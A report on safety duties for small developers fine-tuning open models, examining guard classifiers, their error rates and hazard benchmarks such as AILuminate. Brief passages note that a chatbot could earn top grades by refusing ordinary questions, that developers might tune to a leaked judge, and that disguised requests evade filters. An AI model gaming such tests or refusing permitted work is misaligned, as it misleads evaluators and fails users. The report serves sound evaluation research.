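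Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and those who modify their models. When governments regulate upstream developers, they should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to put safeguards in place where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to add narrow downstream duties if it continues. The evidence for going further was thin when Williams and colleagues wrote. They found verified cases of harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is so hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

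The narrow duties they sketch would not apply to most small developers. The rules would cover a downstream developer only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to suspect an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk. The homework company's 8-billion-parameter model would probably fall outside rules for the most capable models.

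The word "knowingly" could give teams covered by such rules a reason not to test. A team that ran a free benchmark and saw its model's refusals drop sharply would know that it had weakened the safeguards, while a rival that never tested would not. To avoid this, the rules would have to treat a team that finds and repairs a fault better than one that never looks.

### Why a duty on small developers alone can backfire

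Placing the duty on downstream developers alone may also change what upstream developers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between two firms. In the simplest version, the upstream firm raises the product's safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The downstream firm then raises it to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². The product earns r × b₁, which the two firms share.

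As an illustration, suppose c₀ and c₁ are both 1, r is 4, and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm then earns 2 for every unit of safety in the product. With no rule, each adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than it earned. Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 1.6 and makes only the downstream firm responsible.

| | No rule | Minimum of 1.6, downstream firm responsible |
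|---|---|---|
| Safety added upstream | 1 | 0 |
| Safety added downstream | 1 | 1.6 |
| Safety of the finished product | 2 | 1.6 |
| Upstream profit | 3 | 3.2 |
| Downstream profit | 3 | 0.64 |

The upstream firm can now spend nothing on safety, because the downstream firm has to reach a safety level of 1.6 anyway. The downstream firm does more work for about a fifth of its former profit, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator also required the upstream firm to add one unit of safety, the product would return to 2.

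Laufer and colleagues find the effect across a wide range of settings when the minimum is at or below what the firms would have reached anyway. In one of their examples, with three downstream firms, a rule on those firms alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the upstream firm removed the problem.

Laufer illustrates the lesson with restaurants in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. Laufer stresses that the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The game also fits paid models better than free ones. A small developer that downloads open weights usually shares no revenue with the organisation that trained them, so that organisation must have other reasons to invest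 in safety, such as its reputation. The game leaves those reasons out.

### Foresight, restriction and what could come with the download

Opponents of upstream duties reply that a model's makers can't know what everyone will do with it. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that AI developers who share their work don't control everything that goes into it or every later use, so it is futile to try to hold them accountable for all of it. Williams and colleagues accept much of the premise, doubting that upstream developers could predict every risky modification. The makers of an open model are unlikely, for example, to have a homework chatbot in Hausa in mind.

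For small developers, the greater danger may be how upstream developers respond. A company held responsible for every modified version of its model could forbid fine-tuning, store its customers' chats for long periods to watch for breaches, or stop releasing weights. Williams and colleagues warn that such restrictions could stifle innovation and strengthen the largest firms. The homework company would have less testing to do but might lose the model its product depends on.

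Many upstream controls don't work on open weights, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a file once a stranger has downloaded it. The useful duties for open models are those a developer can carry out before release, and shared tools are well suited to those duties. Williams and colleagues suggest voluntary guidance that asks upstream developers to "provide or recommend evaluation benchmarks" for testing modified models. A regulator could go further and require every major open model to come with a tested guard classifier and a test suite.

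To be useful to three people, such a package would need the classifier's error rates in each supported language and the base model's scores on the test suite. It would also need scores from several ordinary fine-tuning runs, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the United States, where makers of food additives must print directions for use on the label so that companies buying the additives stay within safe limits.

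The homework company could then run the same tests on the base model and on its own version, as Hacker and Holweg recommend. Their example is a chatbot that discriminates when it assesses people for car insurance. If the base model discriminates too, they hold its provider responsible; otherwise, they hold whoever modified it responsible.

That rule is hard on small developers in one common case, when harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. The failure appears only in the modified version, so the small developer takes the blame. But one could equally call refusals that can't survive ordinary use a defect in the base model. Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers could build in "buffers", or extra margins of safety, to allow for likely modifications. Requiring this would shift part of the blame back to upstream developers.

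An upstream developer that writes its own test suite may also choose tests that its model passes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want outside groups to lead red-teaming, because companies have little incentive to discover misuse that they can't prevent. Having independent groups write the test suite would reduce this problem. But those groups couldn't test the homework chatbot with its own pupils in mind, so the small developer would still have some testing to do, though less than without the package.

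### The cruxes

Five questions divide the two sides, and evidence could change minds on each.

1. Do the tools stay accurate on products that their makers have never seen? Sceptics should give ground if open classifiers, tried on real messages from many small products, make about as many errors as in their makers' tests, including in languages other than English. Supporters should give ground if errors rise sharply and small teams have no cheap way to notice.

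2. How long does the context work take? If three people can write a policy, test it for their own users and review the flagged cases in about a day a week, missing context is an affordable cost. If the work needs a specialist or a full-time post, free tools don't make the duty realistic.

3. What do teams do after a pass? A comparison of similar small teams with and without free tools would help to settle this. The false-assurance argument fails if teams without the tools mostly do nothing. It succeeds if teams with them drop better checks, or launch riskier products on the strength of a score.

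4. Where do the failures begin? Running the same tests on many base models and their modified versions would show how often a harmful reply comes from the base model, from refusals that ordinary fine-tuning weakened, or from something specific to the product. A large share in the first two groups would strengthen the case for upstream duties. A large share in the third would strengthen the case for leaving the main duty with whoever runs the product.

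5. How would upstream developers respond to a duty? If they released models whose refusals survived ordinary fine-tuning, with working tests and filters attached, the fear of restriction would lose most of its force. If they released fewer open models or banned modification, small developers would be better off with the duty and a free set of tools.

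## Whether open guard classifiers work on a product they were not built for

Open guard classifiers do well in tests that cover familiar harms, in English, with plenty of harmful examples. Their scores can fall sharply when the policy or the language changes. Where harm is rare, even a good classifier can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. A small developer therefore can't tell from published scores how well a classifier will work on its own users' messages.

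### From a message to a verdict

Like any language model, a guard classifier gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, which is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. A chatbot uses these scores to write a whole reply, but many guard classifiers need only one token, such as "yes" or "no".

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, set out the steps for Mistral's classifier. The developer's software puts the setting and strictness in an instruct field, the yes-or-no question in a query field and the text in a document field. The homework company might ask whether a message suggests that the writer may hurt themselves, and the message might be "I don't want to be here any more". The software takes the raw scores for "yes" and "no", ignores all the others, and calculates:

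s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The result lies between 0 and 1. If "yes" has a raw score of 1.2 and "no" has 0.4, s is about 0.69. The software compares s with a threshold, which Mistral sets at 0.5, so this message counts as a yes. The pupil may be in danger or only bored with school. The developer decides what happens next, such as blocking the message, showing a helpline number or sending the case to a person.

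CoPE-B, a classifier from the American company Zentropi, works much the same way but takes a full written policy instead of a single question. According to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model answers "1" if the content meets any of the policy's labels and "0" if it meets none. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a variation in which the first token gives the verdict and that token's probability serves as a confidence score. The model can then write an explanation if a reviewer wants one.

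### How the classifier gets its policy

OpenAI points out that a traditionally trained classifier never sees the policy itself and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, brought language models to this work and used a fixed list of harm categories. The list suits a developer whose rules resemble Meta's. Zentropi finds that classifiers with a fixed list tend to flag too much or miss whatever the list leaves out when a developer supplies a different policy.

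OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the developer's policy along with the text, reasons about both in writing, and then gives a verdict. A developer can read the reasoning to find out why a message failed. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. For some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. To limit this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the reasoning step.

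Shieldstral and CoPE-B don't write out their reasoning, but their makers trained them to base their answers on the policy. Mistral paired the same harmful text with a question about the harm it contains, to which the answer is yes, and one about a related harm, to which the answer is no. Zentropi gave the same text opposite labels under strict and permissive versions of a policy. In both cases, a model that learned only which texts are bad would get some answers wrong.

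The table compares the three policy-adaptive classifiers. The sizes of OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

| | Shieldstral | CoPE-B, text version | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 25.2 billion, with 3.8 billion active at a time | 21 billion (3.6 billion active) or 117 billion (5.1 billion active) |
| Output | One token, with a score | One token, with a score | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
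| Hardware | One consumer graphics card, or an ordinary processor at low volume | One data-centre card with 80 GB of memory | One H100 data-centre card for the larger version |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Languages | Many, with weak spots | Tuned for US English | Held up well outside English in Mistral's tests |

CoPE-B and the OpenAI models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the graphics card still has to hold the whole model. Zentropi advertises CoPE-B as having the running cost of a consumer card, but its weights take up about 52 GB, more than such cards can hold. The homework company would have to rent a larger card or use Zentropi's online service, which has a free tier.

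Engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, installed CoPE-B in June 2026 so that colleagues could use it to refine their policies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing* records a check on a spam message that took 0.16 seconds. At that speed, the homework company's 200,000 daily calls would take about nine hours, one after another. But if half the calls came in the four hours after school, about seven would arrive every second. That is slightly more than the server could answer one at a time, so it would have to process several at once.

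Installing the classifier also took work because Wikimedia's existing software didn't support CoPE-B's underlying model. An engineer first built a version on different software and later moved it to an upgraded system, making more than a dozen code changes along the way. A small developer may not have anyone with that experience.

Models are much slower when they write out their reasoning. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an image-checking task. The model took about 0.09 seconds per image without reasoning and 20 seconds with it, while accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. A pupil won't wait 20 seconds for each message to clear a filter. ROOST therefore recommends a fast classifier for the first pass and a slower one for hard cases. Some newer models can do both jobs, and NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes one that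 lets developers turn reasoning off when speed matters.

### A day of false alarms

Suppose that 0.5% of the homework chatbot's 20,000 daily messages are harmful. That makes 100 harmful messages and 19,900 harmless ones. The company's classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, or 597 messages.

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches. Here it is 90%.
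- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. Here it is 3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are really harmful. The classifier flags 687 messages and 90 of them are harmful, so precision is about 13%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 23%.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harmful examples are in the data. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of them than an ordinary chatbot's traffic, because recall is hard to measure from only a few. The same classifier will therefore have much higher precision and F1 on a test set that is half harmful than on that traffic.

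| | Test set, half harmful | The homework chatbot's day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Caught | 9,000 | 90 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 300 | 597 |
| Precision | 97% | 13% |
| F1 | 93% | 23% |

About 600 of the 687 daily alarms are harmless questions, though a developer who saw an F1 of 93% in a paper might expect nearly every alarm to be real. At a minute each, checking them all takes more than 11 hours a day, and checking the chatbot's own replies would add more. A review console can organise the cases, but someone still has to read them. The company could block every flagged message without review, but then the harmless questions would go unanswered. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

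Some classifiers wrongly flag far more than 3% of harmless questions that look dangerous. In *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared 12 existing guard classifiers with their own new one, LLaDA-Guard. One test used only harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, which is among the most accurate open classifiers on mixed tests, wrongly flagged 23% of them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%. The largest version of Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but it had one of the lowest F1 scores on the mixed tests, so it probably raised few false alarms because it flagged few prompts of any kind.

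Pupils ask many such questions for homework, about genocide in history, drugs in biology and explosions in chemistry. If one in ten harmless messages looked as alarming as those test prompts, and a classifier flagged 23% of them, those messages alone would produce about 460 false alarms a day.

### Moving the threshold

The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier will then miss more harm. The next table uses invented but plausible numbers for the same day.

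| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 1,194 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 597 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 86 | 14 | 299 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 75 | 25 | 60 | 56% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and lets another 15 harmful messages through. That may be a good trade for insults but a terrible one for messages about suicide, so the company would probably want a different threshold for each rule. It could also use two thresholds for one rule, perhaps blocking messages above 0.95 automatically and having a person read those between 0.8 and 0.95. In the example, that person would read 250 messages a day to find 11 harmful ones.

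This method depends on the classifier being well calibrated, which means that about 90% of the texts it scores at about 0.9 are harmful. Lek and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap was 8.8 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate classifiers in the study, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone could end up with misleading scores. If a classifier gives many of its false alarms a score of 0.99, raising the threshold to 0.95 won't remove them.

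Even perfect calibration doesn't carry over from a test set to a product. On a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that nine in ten texts with that score are harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. On the homework chatbot, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. If nothing else changes, the odds become 9 to 199, and only about 4% of messages with that score are harmful. The homework company would have to measure how common harm is on its chatbot. Developers often don't know this rate, which is partly why Lek and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for their comparison.

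LLaDA-Guard scores a text by hiding parts of it and measuring how well the model can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The text gets whichever label helps the model fill in the hidden parts better. The score therefore depends on the whole text rather than one alarming phrase, but computing it takes several passes instead of one.

Alarming phrases in the user's prompt can also affect the verdict on a reply. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and paired each with a harmless prompt and then a harmful one. The verdicts should have stayed the same, but with the harmful prompts the share of replies flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4, compared with 6 for LLaDA-Guard. On the homework chatbot, such an error could block a kind and sensible answer to a pupil who had asked about self-harm.

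### What the published scores measure

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9% across 13 text benchmarks. These include ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot, and XSTest, which tests whether a model overreacts to harmless questions. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is about seven times Shieldstral's size, had the same average. This is good news for a company with one consumer graphics card, because the cheaper model did just as well on average.

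LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was also 84.9%, but Lek and colleagues used six test sets, so the match with Shieldstral is a coincidence. On those six sets, WildGuard averaged 84.8%, Qwen3Guard 82.8%, Llama Guard 3 78.1% and Llama Guard 4 75.8%. A developer who chose Llama Guard 4 over Llama Guard 3 because it was newer would have lost 2.3 points of F1.

Scores differed widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 89% on a set of replies to XSTest's questions but only 51% on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard fell from 92% to 69%, and LLaDA-Guard from 93% to 78%. ToxicChat is the closest of the six to what a small developer's users might type. Some of the drop may be because harm is rarer in real conversations, which lowers F1 by itself, but the homework company would face the same problem.

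The makers of a classifier usually run the tests they report for it. Lek and colleagues have an interest in how LLaDA-Guard scores, though much less in how the 12 other classifiers rank. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested Shieldstral, so most of the evidence about it comes from Mistral. People can often get past a filter by disguising a request, so scores on ordinary text may overstate how well a classifier works against deliberate evasion.

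### A policy the classifier has never seen

Roblox, the online game platform, has rules that would make little sense elsewhere, such as restrictions on talk of political figures, requests for donations and invitations to move to another site. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, built a test from these rules. Roblox's red-teamers attacked a language model, and three policy experts labelled each exchange. A label counted only if at least two experts agreed. The test has 2,872 examples, of which 1,980 break no rule.

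| Classifier | F1 on a general test of harmful prompts (SimpleSafetyTests) | F1 on Roblox's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 15.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 100.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 100.0% | 79.6% |

Llama Guard 3 isn't designed to flag mentions of politicians, so its 3.5% doesn't mean it is a bad classifier. But a developer with unusual rules can't rely on a classifier's fixed list of harms. The homework company would have this problem if it forbade its chatbot to write whole essays, since few general classifiers treat an essay as harmful.

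Roblox Guard's score here is weak evidence for Nandwana and colleagues' claim that the model can adapt to new policies, because they generated training examples from Roblox's own policy document. When they trained it only on public data, without those examples, F1 fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. The result for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, is more encouraging for small developers. Roblox didn't train it for this task, yet it came much closer to Roblox Guard's score than the fixed-taxonomy classifiers did.

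Mistral found a similar effect while building Shieldstral. Calvi and colleagues wrote a new set of harm categories, with different names and boundaries from those in the training data. A version of the model trained only on publicly available safety data caught 46% of the violations. After they added 4.4 million generated examples that contrasted neighbouring categories, recall rose to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%. Blending the weights of several versions then raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 86%. The final model had an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test of the new categories, compared with 94.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

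Results can also depend on how broadly the developer words a question. In the same test, Shieldstral had an F1 of 87% on a broad question about child safety, but 97% on each of two narrower questions about abuse and endangerment. On physical violence, though, the broader category did slightly better. The company would have to try both versions, and every extra question adds 40,000 calls a day.

### Following a policy or agreeing with it

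These results don't show whether an adaptive classifier follows the policy it receives. Ponak warns that a classifier can do well on a benchmark because the judgement it learned in training happens to match the tester's rules. It may then fail when a developer's rules differ from that judgement.

Suppose the homework company tests a classifier on 1,000 messages, and the company's policy matches conventional ideas of harm on 900 of them. A classifier that had learned the conventional ideas perfectly but made no use of the policy would be right 90% of the time. It would be wrong on all of the other 100 messages, which are the kind the company wrote its own policy to cover.

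A tester can separate the two abilities by keeping the content the same and changing the policy. Song and colleagues did this with 265 images and 2,000 test cases, an average of between seven and eight policies per image. Nearly every image was acceptable under some of its policies and forbidden under others. A picture of a naked body might pass under a policy for medical teaching and fail under one for a family app. The researchers calculated F1 and a policy shift score, on which a model earns credit only when its verdict changes correctly with the policy.

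| Model | Average F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion parameters | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever adjusted to a new policy. F1 can mislead because, on a test where half the items are harmful, a program that blocks everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained for the task, shows that a fairly small model can learn to follow a changing policy, but its F1 fell from 87% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 67% on new ones. The test shows that the problem exists, but it covers only images and leaves out Shieldstral, CoPE-B and gpt-oss-safeguard, so it doesn't measure how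 badly the problem affects the models a text chatbot would use.

For those models, the makers' own tests gave different results. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 94% on Mistral's test of new categories and 75% on Zentropi's test of new policies, where CoPE-B had 81%. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 of 94% on physical violence in Mistral's test and 9% on violence in Zentropi's. The tests differ in several ways. Mistral used a language model to write its examples and asked a short question about each, while Zentropi took posts from internet forums and judged them against written policies.

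ROOST says the people who use its tools repeatedly complain about the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models. Its library of ready-made policies includes one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation and OpenAI's teen-safety rules. Because policies differ in structure, a good one can still give poor results with the wrong model, and ROOST advises developers to check that each policy suits their classifier.

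The homework company could run a small version of the experiment itself by having the classifier judge 50 requests for essay help under two policies, one that allows complete essays and one that forbids them. If the classifier gives nearly the same verdicts both times, it isn't following the policy.

### Other languages, and facts outside the text

A guard classifier's English scores are a poor guide to its performance in other languages. In Mistral's tests, WildGuard and Shieldstral had the same F1 on English prompts, but their scores differed in other languages.

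| F1 on users' prompts | WildGuard | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| French | 77.3% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Arabic | 33.5% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Indonesian | 41.8% | 55.5% | 78.5% |
| Languages not listed separately | 42.6% | 68.7% | 82.3% |

F1 depends on the share of harmful texts, which may vary between languages, so comparing models within a row is safer than comparing rows. On Indonesian prompts, Shieldstral scores 23 percentage points lower than gpt-oss-safeguard. When the models judge a chatbot's replies, the scores are 94% for Shieldstral and 95% for gpt-oss-safeguard. A company serving Indonesian pupils might therefore use Shieldstral for its chatbot's replies and a different classifier for what pupils type. Mistral gives no separate figure for Hausa, so a company working in that language would have to test the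 classifiers itself.

The language a policy is written in can also affect a guard classifier's scores. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a project on chatbots that advise refugees. Native speakers scored replies to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the team used the recurring failures to write policies in English and Farsi. The policies had the same content in both languages, but the guard classifiers' scores often differed depending on which language was used.

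The same project found that classifiers approved claims they had no means of checking, such as whether an aid organisation existed or a law was still in force. Similarly, if a homework chatbot gave a distressed pupil a helpline number that no longer works, a classifier that reads only the text would probably approve it. Zentropi lists this as a limitation of CoPE-B, which it says can't judge misinformation unless the developer supplies the relevant facts.

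Mozilla.ai tried giving the judging model access to tools such as web search. In a session with 35 participants, 90% of the verdicts were the same with and without the tools, although in one case a search exposed a factual error that the judge had missed without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano rarely searched. Searching also adds time and cost, so it would be better used on the few replies that contain a phone number or a legal claim than on all 20,000 a day.

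### Labelling the company's own messages

The best evidence for the homework company would be a sample of its own traffic, labelled by people who know its policy. Zentropi tells even existing customers to use such a sample to reset their threshold when they switch to CoPE-B. The new model tends to give more confident scores than the previous version, so their old threshold may be wrong.

Measuring false alarms takes fairly little time. Two people could both read the same 1,000 random messages in about five and a half hours each, at 20 seconds a message. If they find that the classifier wrongly flagged 30 of the harmless ones, its actual false positive rate is probably between 2% and 4%. They would also learn where they disagree about the policy, and the third member of the team could settle those cases, much as Roblox required two of its three experts to agree.

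Misses are much harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about five harmful ones, too few to estimate recall. Sampling only the messages that the classifier let through doesn't help much, because in the earlier example about one in 1,900 of them is harmful. The team could read messages that scored just below the threshold, or run a second classifier and read the cases where the two disagree. Either method finds more misses for the same effort, but neither finds harmful messages that every classifier scores as clearly safe.

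The company could also ask teachers or a school counsellor to help write 100 harmful messages in the way pupils write. If the classifier caught 90 of them, it would probably catch between 83% and 94% of all messages like those. Invented examples may be easier to recognise than what a frightened 12-year-old really types, so the team should add real messages as they turn up, if the school allows it to keep them.

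Free software makes it easier to compare several classifiers on the same sample. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* presents a tool that handles classifiers' different input and output formats, so a developer can switch between them by changing a name in the code. Switching may help with a common complaint Mozilla.ai reports, that classifiers fail in a company's particular setting because the harm categories don't fit or users' messages look nothing like the training data.

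A single company's sample would show only whether open classifiers work on that company's product. To find out whether they generally work on unfamiliar products, researchers would need samples from many small developers, labelled by the same method and covering several languages. Each developer would need to publish only its policy, its threshold and its counts of catches, misses and false alarms, and could keep its users' messages private.

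## What hazard benchmarks can tell a small developer about a fine-tuned model

A hazard benchmark can show the homework company whether fine-tuning has badly damaged its model's refusals. It is much less reliable for detecting small changes, because scores vary with the random seed, the prompts and the judge model. Even a very good score applies only to the kinds of conversation in the test.

### What AILuminate tests

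AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, covers twelve categories of physical hazards (such as violent crime and self-harm), non-physical hazards (such as hate speech), and contextual hazards (such as unqualified medical advice). Several outside vendors wrote about 24,000 prompts in each language for MLCommons. Half are public and meant for practice, and the other half, 1,000 per category, are hidden and used for the official test. Some are blunt requests for something harmful and others are moderately deceptive, but none comes from a real malicious or vulnerable user.

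A group of judge models then marks each reply as violating or not. MLCommons tuned the group mainly to avoid passing harmful replies, while limiting how many harmless ones it fails. Each failure counts towards the prompt's category, so if a chatbot answered a question about fraud with a racist insult, the failure would count in the category that covers fraud.

The test covers the whole chatbot, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), settings and any filters. MLCommons treats a change to any of these as a new system. The homework company could test its model together with its guard classifier, but the grade would no longer apply once it rewrote the system prompt. The company wouldn't have to hand over any code, because the test only sends prompts and collects replies.

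AILuminate doesn't check whether replies are useful, so a chatbot that refused everything could earn the top grade. MLCommons considers such a system an outlier. But a homework chatbot might also improve its grade by refusing ordinary history questions about genocide.

Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French to the original English. The benchmark's overview page lists Chinese as available in one place and as still in development in another. It also lists Hindi as in development. A company working in English and Hausa could use AILuminate only for English.

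MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It adds attacks to AILuminate's hazards and measures how much less safe a model is under attack than in the ordinary test. The draft covers English prompts, using either text alone or text with an image. MLCommons tested open-weight models but removed their names from the results, so the results can't help a small developer choose a base model.

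### How the five grades work

AILuminate grades a chatbot mostly by comparing it with a reference system. The last column of this table uses an invented violation rate for the reference system of 5%, or 600 violating replies to the 12,000 hidden prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of replies | 11 or fewer |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's number | 12 to 299 |
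| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's number | 300 to 900 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 901 to 1,800 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | 1,801 or more |

A fine-tuned model could go from 300 violating replies to 900 and still be graded Good. The grade is too coarse to show a team what its own training did, and the team would learn more from the number of violating replies. Grades for each category help a little, since a model can have a good overall grade and still be weak on self-harm.

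Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, so a chatbot could drop a grade without changing if MLCommons adopted a safer reference system. A school comparing two products should therefore check that both grades come from the same version of the benchmark. On its FAQ page, MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety in one answer and as the minimum acceptable level in another. It also warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

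### Secret prompts and four ways to run the test

MLCommons hides the official prompts so that developers can't tune a model to them, and keeps its judge models and their training data private. A developer with a copy of the judge could keep adjusting its chatbot until the judge passed the replies, whether or not a person would pass them.

This secrecy also hinders honest developers, who receive their grades after an official test but no list of the replies that failed. The homework company might learn that its chatbot did poorly on self-harm but have no examples to correct and no way to check whether the judge was right.

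MLCommons offers three less formal tests alongside the official one.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | A tenth of the practice set, about 1,200 | Llama Guard | Trying out the benchmark |
| Offline practice | All 12,000 practice prompts | An open model such as Llama Guard | Repeated testing during development |
| Online practice | A random half or so of the full set | MLCommons' private judge | Preparing for the official test |
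| Official | All 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private judge | A grade the developer can publish |

The demo runs on free software under an Apache 2.0 licence, and a developer can use it without asking permission. An official test starts with an inquiry form, and the developer can't leave out categories that don't suit its product. For the first public results, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and also offered places to its sponsors. A three-person company is more likely to use the demo or the offline test, where it can also read every failed reply.

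MLCommons expects the offline test to perform much like the official one in most cases. A fine-tuned model may be an exception, because the open judge can misclassify the kind of reply that fine-tuning sometimes produces.

### The same training, different scores

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a fine-tuned model's safety score varies by chance. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets, each with 14,624 pairs of instructions and answers. They repeated every run five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests spread evenly over 44 categories, and used a judge model to count the requests it fulfilled.

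In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. The seed probably didn't cause the whole gap, because the models wrote these replies at a temperature of 0.7, which lets chance affect the choice of words. When a user asked for something cruel to say about Asian students, one fine-tuned model reprimanded the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

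Refusals still weakened in every case. To find out why, the researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its harmfulness rose far less. Most of the original increase in harmfulness therefore seems to come from the new content in the datasets rather than from the training process.

SORRY-Bench measures whether a model complies with a request, not how bad the response is. When a user asked for insults to throw at a mother-in-law over dinner, the fine-tuned Llama produced a mild remark about the economy and the fine-tuned Mistral produced a string of obscenities, but the benchmark counted each response as one failure.

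A developer that fine-tunes through a company's online service may find testing harder. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and its harmfulness fell, which they attribute to safeguards that OpenAI adds behind the scenes. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten prompts in the benchmark, and they had to finish without those prompts. A small company whose product depends on such an account would be wise to ask the provider before sending thousands of harmful requests.

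### When the verdict depends on the benchmark and the judge

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, found that the choice of test can even reverse the conclusion. The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless English datasets. They tried four training settings for each and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. To test safety, they used 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

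The table shows four of the results, using the version of each model that was most accurate on its new task.

| Model and training data | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Harmful replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school maths | 46% → 68% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen 4B, school maths | 58% → 73% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78% → 87% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
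| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice science | 86% → 91% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

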